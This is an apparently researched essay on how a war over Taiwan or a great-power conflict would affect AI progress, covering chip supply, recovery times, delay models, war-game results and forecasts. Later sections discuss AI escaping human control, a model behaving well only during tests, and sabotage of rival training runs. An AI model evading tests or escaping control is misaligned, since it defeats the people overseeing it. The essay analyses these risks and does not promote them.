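The most specific argument that a war would halt AI concerns Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the chips that train and run advanced AI, and most of its factories are there. The argument has four steps:

1. China invades or blockades Taiwan.
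2. Fighting destroys TSMC's factories, or a blockade stops their exports.
3. AI companies can no longer get new chips in large numbers.
4. Training runs stop growing, and AI progress stalls.

Losing Taiwan's chip factories would more likely delay AI progress by a few years than stop it. AI companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, at least for the next few years, but they would keep the chips they already had, and better algorithms would get more out of them.

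### How much of the supply comes from Taiwan

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips. Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, which covers a TSMC ceremony in December 2026, puts TSMC's share of these chips at more than 90%. TSMC makes nearly all of its most advanced chips, a generation called 2nm, in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan produced virtually all of the advanced chips that leading AI models need.

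The main alternative is TSMC's own site in Arizona. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) describes a $265 billion plan for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. So far only one of the chip plants is in volume production:

| Arizona plant | Chips | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4nm | since late 2024 |
| Second | 3nm | planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
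| Third | 2nm and a newer type, A16 | planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | – | construction began in March 2026 |
| Fifth | – | construction began in December 2026 |

The dates for the second and third plants come from Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). The third plant might start earlier than TSMC promises. According to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), TSMC would begin moving equipment into the second plant in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027. If the third plant also needs about nine months from then to reach volume production, it could start in mid-2028.

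The first plant already produces a lot. Trading Center reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and that AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. These figures don't show how many AI chips the plant could make, because a silicon wafer holds far fewer large AI chips than small phone chips.

The Arizona factories also can't yet finish the most advanced AI chips. These chips need advanced packaging, which connects several chips so that they can exchange data quickly. Mint reports that TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan. Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging, might take over some of the work in a war, but customers would need time to switch.

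Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC has since expanded its plans, but most of the new plants will open too late to change that. Mint quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying American factories had made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips the country uses. He expects them to supply 40% of demand and later 50%.

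There is also little spare capacity. At the December ceremony, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked that he had no more wafers to share with customers. If the company can't meet demand with its Taiwanese factories running, the Arizona plant couldn't come close to replacing them.

### How long it would take to replace TSMC

A blockade would probably do less lasting damage than an invasion. Factories that survived a blockade could start exporting again when it ended. An invasion would probably leave many of them destroyed or unusable, and companies would have to replace them elsewhere.

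TSMC's first Arizona plant gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a chip factory. The company announced it in 2020, broke ground in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. That was in peacetime, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan. After a war, many companies would try to build factories at once and compete for the same machines and skilled workers.

Estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to about 15 years, partly because they measure different things. The 20-month figure is how long TSMC's rivals would need to catch up with its technology. The 15-year figure, from 2022, is how long the world's chip output might stay at the level of the early 2000s.

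The 15-year estimate assumes that much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers' experience, which other companies can't buy along with the machines. A large share of a new factory's chips may be defective at first, and reducing that share can take years. Samsung and Intel also use materials from Taiwan, so their output could fall too. But 15 years now looks too pessimistic, since TSMC has shown it can make advanced chips in volume in the United States.

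### The 30% estimate and what it assumes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would delay transformative AGI, their term for AI that does nearly all valuable work cheaply, past 2043. They pointed out that China openly says it intends to take Taiwan and is building up its military to be capable of it. They thought that even without a wider war, sanctions after an invasion would shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

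They also thought that progress towards AGI would itself make war more likely. If the United States were about to build AGI, a country such as Russia might expect to lose its export markets, military power and standing in the world, and might attack while it still could.

A critic objected that they relied too heavily on TSMC. Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make some of its best chips. In reply, they said they had never assumed that AGI was impossible without TSMC. They expected its loss to delay AGI by "a handful of years" while Nvidia and Samsung worked through several tasks:

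- Nvidia would have to outbid other customers for Samsung's production lines, and Samsung would have to get out of some existing contracts.
- Engineers would have to adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's manufacturing process.
- Samsung would have to make new masks, the stencils that print a design onto silicon, and reduce the number of faulty chips.
- Samsung would need new factories to replace the volume Nvidia had been getting from TSMC, while TSMC's other customers also looked for suppliers.

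Investors might also hesitate to pay for those factories until they knew whether the conflict would spread or end.

In 2023 they doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple, which made far more money, but that doubt is out of date. Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* describes Nvidia as TSMC's biggest customer, with Apple close behind. Nvidia could therefore probably get a larger share of whatever capacity survived, and phone makers would bear more of the shortage. Outbidding phone makers would help less if AI companies were already using most of Samsung's advanced lines when the war began.

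The clarification also makes the 30% chance of derailment look rather high. They thought a delay of a few years might have an even chance of pushing AGI past 2043, if AGI was otherwise likely to arrive in the five or ten years before then. A 30% chance of derailment would then imply about a 60% chance of losing TSMC. The implied chance would be lower if they expected some wars to do much more damage than a delay of a few years.

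The war estimate has little effect on their overall forecast, though. If they had assumed no risk of war, their 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would have risen only to about 0.6%. For 2100, they lowered the chance that war would derail progress to 10%, because the world would have decades to recover and try again.

### Whether an invasion would come before advanced AI

In early 2026, some people on an AI forum argued that China might well start a war over Taiwan for older political reasons, before either government took the prospect of AGI seriously. They pointed to China's military build-up, its purpose-built landing barges and its exercises with civilian ferries. China's leaders may also want to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. AI forecasts that include a war over Taiwan often assume instead that it would be about AI.

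Around that time, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These figures probably leave out blockades, which could also cut off the supply of chips.

The odds should be lower now, since almost all of 2026 has passed without an invasion. If the 37% was spread evenly over four years, the risk was about 11% a year, and the chance of an invasion from 2027 to 2029 would be about 29%. This adjustment is rough because traders may have learned other things since then.

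The argument was stronger when prominent forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s. Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a war over Taiwan would have to start very soon to come before it. The argument matters more to someone who agrees with the AI Impacts median of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, because that leaves about 15 years in which a war could happen.

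AI progress could also lead China to invade Taiwan sooner. Taiwan's importance to the chip supply has long given China a reason not to attack (the "silicon shield"). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that US export controls are weakening that protection. The less access China has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it would lose by destroying the factories, while the United States would still lose a great deal.

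The new chip plants in Arizona could give China a deadline for attacking Taiwan, because an attack would do the most harm to American AI if it came before the United States could manage without Taiwan's factories. Xi Jinping has ordered China's military to be ready to invade by 2027, before most of the Arizona plants will open.

But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think political aims will matter more to China's leaders than AI will. Xi also has reasons to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about how well an army with little combat experience would perform. His government may not believe AGI is close, and it has put more emphasis on using AI in industry and the military.

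### What happens when the number of chips stops growing

Suppose a company's supply of computing hardware and the efficiency of its algorithms each grow threefold a year, which is close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimates for the industry. The company's effective compute then grows ninefold a year and reaches 81 times today's level in two years.

Now suppose a war stops all deliveries of new chips, but the company keeps its old ones and its algorithms go on improving at the same rate. Effective compute grows only threefold a year, so it takes four years to reach the same level. If that level were enough for AI to escape human control, the war would have delayed the date from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030.

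The calculation is easy to adapt, because growing 81-fold means tripling four times. The number of years is

T = 4 / (h + a)

Here *h* is the number of times hardware triples each year, and *a* is the number of times algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Both are normally 1. In the basic war scenario, *h* falls to zero.

The assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate may be too optimistic, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, and an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Cutting *a* to one half would double the wait from four years to eight.

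Losing the factories could also stop algorithms from improving. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithms improve only while research effort keeps growing. If effort depended entirely on the number of chips, algorithms would stop improving once that number stopped growing, and AI progress would stall. But research effort includes people's work too, and companies could still hire more people. AI could also do more of the research, although it would need some of the same chips.

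Installed chips would also fail over time, and companies couldn't easily replace them. If companies lost a fifth of their computing power each year, *h* would be about −0.2, and reaching the target would take five years. They would probably keep chips longer than usual, since they often replace working ones because newer chips are faster and cheaper to run.

Some new chips would still arrive. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a rough simulation of a war's effect on the AI race, assumes that the flow of chips to American AI companies would shrink by a factor of 12 to 18. It also assumes that the US government might give the leading company its rivals' computing power, which would multiply the leader's own by 2.5. That increase equals about ten months of new chips at normal growth rates.

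The next table compares these possibilities. Apart from the factor of 2.5, the figures are invented to show how much each assumption matters.

| After the war begins | Years to reach 81 times today's effective compute |
|---|---|
| No war, for comparison | 2 |
| No new chips | 4 |
| No new chips, but the leading company gets 2.5 times as much computing power from its rivals | 3.2 |
| A tenth of last year's chip supply continues and doubles every year | 3.5 |
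| No new chips, and a fifth of computing power is lost each year | 5 |
| No new chips, and algorithms improve at half speed | 8 |
| No new chips, a fifth of computing power is lost each year, and algorithms improve at half speed | 13.5 |

A war would therefore slow AI progress most if better algorithms depend heavily on bigger experiments. Nobody has tested this directly, because researchers have never had to work for years without a growing supply of chips.

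The table also assumes that normal chip supplies never return. If they stopped for five years and hardware then resumed growing threefold a year, AI would end up about two and a half years behind, provided algorithms had kept improving at their usual rate. That is consistent with a delay of "a handful of years".

The delay also depends on how close AI is to the relevant ability. If reaching it takes only nine times today's effective compute, losing all new chips would lengthen the wait from one year to two. A war that began after companies had installed enough chips might cause almost no delay.

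### Taiwan in the Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams compete to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports observations from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

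In the standard game, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Without knowing what the others will do, each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a blockade or a treaty, and decides how to use its research capacity. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

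Taiwan came up often, and in about a third of the more recent games China invaded the island and seized TSMC's factories, mainly because of competition for computing power. Losing the factories set American companies back significantly. In some games the seizure also helped China, which restarted the factories for its own use.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that, in the games they studied, losing chips tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. When China blockaded Taiwan, American companies' research slowed and the United States retaliated, which made the world less stable. Taiwan was important, but it generally didn't decide who won.

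This result is weak evidence about a real war. The facilitators helped design the game, and they decided how much research capacity a team lost when its chip supply failed. If they already believed a shortage would only slow AI down, the games were likely to turn out that way. They also wrote the paper, and had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games.

Some of the game's assumptions were reasonable, however. The facilitators assumed that TSMC's Arizona production would start in 2026 or 2027 and worried that 2028 was more likely. The first plant entered volume production in late 2024, although it makes older chips than the factories in Taiwan. China's success in restarting those factories seems less realistic, because China would need imported machines and parts and the cooperation of Taiwanese engineers.

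The games may be more useful for showing how people behave in a race. Teams that fell behind sometimes attacked the leading team to stop it from completing advanced AI. Military conflict generally made it harder to introduce AI safely, because the teams lost data centres, researchers and safety work, and had more reason to hurry.

### How the loss could shrink America's lead over China

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States leads China in AI largely because American companies have better access to advanced chips. Export controls have already forced China to rely more on its own factories. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had to delay a model because it lacked computing power. If Taiwan's factories closed, the United States would lose its main source of new chips, while China's own production could continue.

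Suppose the leading American company has nine times as much computing power as its Chinese rival when the war starts, and then gets no new chips. How long its advantage lasts depends on how fast China can add computing power:

| Growth of the Chinese company's computing power | Time until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 1.4 years |
| 2 times a year | 3.2 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 5.4 years |

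The ninefold gap is close to the starting point in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, which took its figures for two fictional companies from the *AI 2027* scenario. The simulation also assumes that the Chinese company would keep growing fivefold a year. The American company would be growing only about 3.4-fold, so the Chinese company would catch up in about 2031 even without a war.

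Fivefold growth is probably too fast for a country at war. China also gets some of its computing power from chips made in Taiwan, and US export controls make it hard for China to buy the machines it needs to produce advanced chips in volume. A US blockade could disrupt China's factories further. The US would almost certainly stop the remaining legal chip sales to China and do more to prevent smuggling.

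The United States would also start with more chips and would still have the Arizona plants and Intel. It might keep its advantage in computing power for years, even as its progress slowed. Which country would gain depends mostly on how quickly each could expand domestic production, and there is little evidence on that.

A smaller American lead could make AI more dangerous, even if a war delayed AI progress, because the leading company would have less time for safety work. In one version of the simulation, China also steals a leading American model, and the American lead falls to three or eight months, depending on when the invasion happens. The simulation's two invasion dates, March and November 2026, have both passed.

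The Intelligence Rising games suggest that competitors might not take time for safety even when they could. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators nearly always gave teams the explicit option of delaying their most advanced AI because of safety concerns, but no team chose to.

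## Whether a major war would halt AI development

A war between great powers could damage Taiwan's chip factories, wreck power grids and data centres, end trade between the countries that build AI, frighten off investors and take researchers away from their work. Most such wars would probably delay AI by years. To halt it for decades, a war would have to leave every advanced country unable or unwilling to rebuild. But governments at war spend heavily on technology, so some AI work might go faster.

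### What separates a delay from a halt

AI companies add chips so quickly that they could replace even enormous losses within a few years, provided the factories survived. Suppose a war destroys a share *d* of the world's AI chips and stops the stock from growing for *s* years, after which it returns to the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Hardware then ends up behind its peacetime path by

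delay = s + ln(1 / (1 − d)) / ln(3.3)

The second part is surprisingly small:

| Share of AI chips destroyed | Years of normal growth lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 3.9 |

Losing 90% of all AI chips would set AI development back about two years, plus however long the war kept companies from adding more. Damaged factories would keep companies from adding chips for longer, but better algorithms could make up for some of the missing hardware.

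A halt of decades therefore needs a very large *s*. A war would have to ruin the chip industry in every country that has one, and leave those countries too poor or disorganised to replace it. Destroying computers wouldn't be enough, because a company can copy a trained model's files to several continents, and thousands of people know how to build another model. The survivors might also choose not to rebuild. If they blamed AI for the war, they might support a lasting ban that nobody would accept today.

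### Data centres and helium in the Iran war

Limited attacks damaged data centres during the Iran war of 2026. In March, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. At first, the disruption seemed local and limited.

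AWS splits each region into at least three zones so that customers' work can move if one fails. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but a military campaign can hit several zones because they all lie within 100 kilometres of each other. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. According to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS later said it couldn't restore the Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the Emirates. It had no way left to recover the Bahrain data that customers hadn't moved in time.

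A country with drones can disable a cluster of data centres for many months. But most of the Bahrain customers had already moved their work elsewhere, and AI companies could do the same as long as they had spare computing power in other countries. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States. An enemy would have to hit sites across the American mainland to destroy most of it, and would risk nuclear retaliation.

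The strikes could also slow construction. Reuters reports that the Emirates is revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and may spread out the buildings, put some underground or make them blast-resistant. These changes would probably raise the cost.

The same war cut the supply of helium, which chip makers use to keep silicon wafers at a steady temperature during etching. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium and ships nearly all of it through the Strait of Hormuz, which the fighting closed to most traffic. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that short-term prices more than doubled and that one American supplier told a customer to expect at most half its usual amount. Even with the strait open, damage to a Qatari gas plant would cut the country's helium exports by 14%, and repairs could take up to five years.

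The helium shortage hadn't ended by October, seven months after the strikes, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Yet AI development didn't visibly slow. Many chip makers had long-term contracts that protected them from the immediate shortage, and METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up. A regional war can do lasting damage to one link in the supply chain without stopping the industry. A great-power war could break many links at once and leave companies with fewer places to find substitutes.

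### Power, trade, money and people

Power grids may be easier to disable than the data centres they supply. Large transformers are heavy and often custom-made, and they can take years to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal for deterring rival AI projects, lists nearby power plants and chip-cooling systems among the targets for hackers. Such an attack could idle thousands of undamaged chips. Data centres with their own gas turbines would keep running longer if they could still get gas.

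An enemy could disrupt AI development without a physical attack. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that hostile governments could use propaganda to inflame local opposition to data centres and to the electricity and water projects that serve them. They could also interfere with satellites or suppliers. These methods would slow construction more than they would reduce existing computing power.

A halt in trade between the United States and China would hurt both countries. China makes a large share of the world's electrical equipment and processes most of its rare earths, while American customers buy many Chinese exports. A war would force each side to build industries it had relied on the other country to provide. AI companies would compete with missile and ship factories for metals, skilled workers and electricity.

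A major war might cut off private money for AI, because investors could have large losses and no idea when AI companies would make a profit. But a government that thought AI would help it win could replace that money, since wartime governments can borrow far more than any start-up can. Whether war reduced AI spending would depend on how much officials expected from AI.

In a major war, AI companies could lose researchers to military service. They could also lose researchers who come from enemy countries. A large share of the AI researchers at American institutions grew up in China, and a war with China could lead them to leave or lead the government to bar them from sensitive work. But governments have learned to protect some scientists. Britain let the physicist Henry Moseley fight in the First World War, and he was killed in 1915 at the age of 27. In the Second World War, Britain and the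 United States kept most of their best physicists in laboratories.

None of these losses alone would set AI development back by decades. A long war that combined several of them might delay it by five or ten years, though nobody has a good way to calculate how long.

### Nuclear war

A large nuclear war is the most plausible cause of a decades-long halt in AI development. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that smoke from burning cities after a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Some other scientists expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. Even without cooling from smoke, the survivors would have lost many of the cities, ports and power stations that chip production relies on, and would need to spend decades on food, housing and basic industry.

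Countries far from the fighting could still have universities and working computers. But all the factories that make leading-edge chips are in the Northern Hemisphere, mostly in countries that could be targets. People in Brazil or Australia could run AI models on surviving chips for a while, but to make more chips they would have to recreate one of the world's most complicated industries.

A smaller exchange might delay AI development by years. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. In 1962 an American test high above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A similar explosion over a modern country could do far more harm because much more now depends on electronics, though estimates vary widely. If repairs to the grid took a few years and the rest of the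 economy survived, AI development would probably resume.

### How the Second World War sped up computing

War has also produced some of the technology that AI depends on. Colossus, an early electronic computer that British codebreakers began using in 1944, helped them read messages between senior German commanders. The US Army paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, because it needed to calculate the paths of artillery shells faster. They finished it in late 1945, too late to help win the war, but it influenced the computers that followed.

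In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the effects of inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the US agency behind much of the wartime work on radar and mass-produced penicillin. Places with more of this research later produced more patents, technology companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies the agency had funded.

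This is good evidence that war can change which technologies advance and where, but weaker evidence that war speeds up technology overall. Some of the engineers who built radar would have invented something else in peacetime. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that American manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as factories switched products and struggled with shortages.

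The Second World War also destroyed computers and interrupted research. Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, and Allied bombing destroyed it two years later. John Atanasoff built an early electronic computer in Iowa but left it in 1942 to do war work for the US Navy. The countries that made the most progress in computing had money, safe laboratories and a military problem that computers could solve.

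AI development in a modern war would lack some of the advantages that computing had in the Second World War. Engineers built ENIAC from about 18,000 vacuum tubes that American industry already knew how to make, and German bombers couldn't reach their workshop. An advanced AI chip may need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and fast memory from South Korea. Missiles and hackers could also reach data centres thousands of kilometres from the front.

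Military contracts made an enormous difference to computing in the Second World War because the field had received little money before then. AI, by contrast, already attracts vast private investment, and extra money won't buy more chips than manufacturers can produce. A government could still help by redirecting chips and electricity from other industries to AI companies. It could also pay those companies to focus on military uses, which might improve AI for drones and cyberattacks without bringing general AI any closer.

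The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies adapt to each other. As drones became more important, both sides invested in jamming equipment and even simple nets to stop them. Wartime AI could advance in the same way, through many rapid improvements to systems for particular tasks. An AI system escaping human control would also need to do some of those tasks well, such as breaking into computer networks.

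### Why a delayed AI could be more dangerous

A war would mainly delay when AI systems become able to escape human control. It would also tend to give them more opportunities to escape, because armies would want them to do things that no company would allow in peacetime.

Speed is a strong reason to give AI authority in war. If an enemy's AI can direct a swarm of drones in seconds, an officer who insists on approving each move may lose the battle. Commanders could therefore connect AI to weapons, communications and supply networks before they knew how it would behave. If such a system later pursued the wrong goal, it would already have the access it needed.

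Commanders might also trust AI too much when it advises them in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders would make decisions under time pressure while receiving huge amounts of AI-generated data. An error in that data could start or widen a war even if the AI had no harmful goal.

Testing would probably suffer as well. A company may cut a month of tests in peacetime because it fears losing customers, and a government at war may do the same because it fears losing territory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing prioritizes being first to build AGI over reducing its risks, and a war would strengthen that pressure.

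Wartime secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. METR's researchers could study Anthropic from the inside in 2026 because the company invited them, and a wartime government might not invite outsiders. Britain kept Colossus, its wartime codebreaking computer, secret until the 1970s, so most computer scientists couldn't learn from it for three decades. Similar secrecy around a dangerous AI model could hide its flaws from the people best able to fix them.

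Countries at war would also find it nearly impossible to agree to pause AI development, since neither side would let enemy inspectors into the data centres that run its military AI. Even after a ceasefire, it might take years to build enough trust for an agreement.

A war might make some projects more careful. A government might take over a careless company, disconnect its systems from the internet and restrict who could use them. Armed forces also have strict rules for some weapons, because a weapon that attacks its own side is useless. But these precautions mostly guard against spies and accidents, and they might do little to detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

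Suppose again that control has a 20% chance of failing today and that good safety research cuts that chance by a tenth each year. A peaceful four-year delay would bring it down to about 13%. If a war caused the same delay but also stopped the research and led armies to give AI more authority, the chance could instead rise to 30%. In this invented example, the wartime delay leaves people in more danger than no delay would.

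### Whether advanced AI could itself cause a war

Some researchers think the race to build AI could start a war that delays AI development. A country might attack to secure AI's advantages for itself or to keep a rival from getting them. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out to examine both motives. An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming too powerful later is called a preventive war.

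*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have fought preventive wars before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It adds that they may not do so over AI, because leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief would make war less likely but also lead them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. They might change their minds if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly, and might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

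A government could try less drastic measures first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a state might begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly sabotage its training data or have hackers spoil a training run. If that failed, it might openly attack the power supply, bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper presents the threat of such attacks as a way to keep any one country from racing ahead, and says bombing would probably be unnecessary. Each step is dangerous because it gives the other side a reason to retaliate.

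*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war only under narrow conditions. One is that China doesn't attack because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. That would require a very close race, with almost all AI resources going into building superintelligence and little left for safety. Part of the paper's argument relies on the Intelligence Rising games, so it isn't independent evidence that a country losing the race would attack.

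The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues the opposite in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He says the first country with AGI would gain less on the battlefield than people imagine, so its rivals would have less reason to attack.

He first argues that intelligence has limits in war. A capable enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 looks brilliant now, but French and British generals could have trapped the advancing army if they had understood its plan sooner. AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed. Early military AGI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

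Speed would help more, but opponents would adapt and target whatever gave the other side an advantage. An army would have to keep replacing its drones and other equipment, so factory output would limit how much it could use. Cyberattacks would be limited too, because AGI couldn't reliably break into a system with no outside connection. Above all, a country with AGI couldn't be sure of destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and a single surviving missile could do intolerable harm.

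Weisiger is convincing about AGI as a better military tool, but less so about a superintelligence that could invent weapons nobody has thought of. He grants that such weapons would greatly change war, though he expects nuclear deterrence and political resistance to limit what a country could do with them. His conclusion also depends on leaders agreeing with him, because a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to become unbeatable could attack anyway.

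Nobody knows which belief will prevail. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the uncertain period before AGI might be more dangerous than the race itself. In that period, governments could be acting on rumours about how close a rival was to AGI.

### How likely experts think a world war is

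The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 experts in strategy and forecasting from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Its *Global Foresight 2036* reports that more than 40% expected another world war, defined as a conflict among great powers on several fronts, within ten years. The previous year's figure was 40%, according to Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025), so this fear has held steady.

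The 40% is the share of surveyed experts who expected a world war, not the average probability they would assign to one. If the 40% who expected war each thought it was 60% likely and everyone else thought it was 10% likely, the average would be 30%. If those figures were 90% and 40%, the average would be 60%.

Of those who expected such a war, 43% guessed it would start in Taiwan or the nearby seas, 25% in Eastern Europe and 13% in the Middle East. Far more respondents, 70%, thought China would try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier, so many of them evidently think a war over Taiwan could stay limited. Only 22% expected anyone to use nuclear weapons in the next decade, and such use would usually be much smaller than the large exchange needed to halt AI for decades.

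The sample isn't representative of the world's experts. Respondents came from the Atlantic Council's own network, about half were American, and roughly three quarters were over 50. Most weren't AI specialists. Of all respondents, 58% expected AI to match or exceed people at any mental task by 2036. The order of events matters most here, but the published findings don't show whether respondents expected AI to reach that level before or after the war.

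### What a chance of war does to a forecast

To adjust a forecast for war, multiply the chance of war by the length of the delay. If there is a 25% chance of a war that delays AI by four years, the average date moves by

0.25 × 4 years = 1 year

The median date may move much less than the average. Suppose Ingrid is sure that, without a war, AI will become able to escape control in 2030. If she gives a 25% chance to a war that delays this by four years, her average date becomes 2031, but her median stays at 2030 because she still thinks that year is 75% likely. Yusuf spreads his probability evenly over 20 years, so the same chance of delay moves his median by a full year.

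Very different risks can also change the average by the same amount. A 2% chance of a nuclear war that delays AI by 50 years adds one year to the average, as much as the shorter war does. But Ingrid's median doesn't change, and Yusuf's moves by only about two and a half months. If the nuclear war stopped AI forever, neither would have an average date.

War can delay AI only if it comes first, so it matters less to people who expect AI soon. Suppose the 25% chance of war covers the next ten years and the risk is the same each year, or about 2.8%. Counting from the end of 2026, a four-year delay would then have these effects:

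| Expected date without a war | Chance that war comes first | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 1.4 months |
| End of 2032 | 16% | 8 months |
| End of 2042 | 37% | 18 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland would hardly need to change their 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. On these assumptions, AI Impacts' median date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which excludes major disruptions to science, would move to about 2043 or 2044. Metaculus users forecast what will actually happen, so their dates should already include some risk of war, and adding a delay would count that risk twice.
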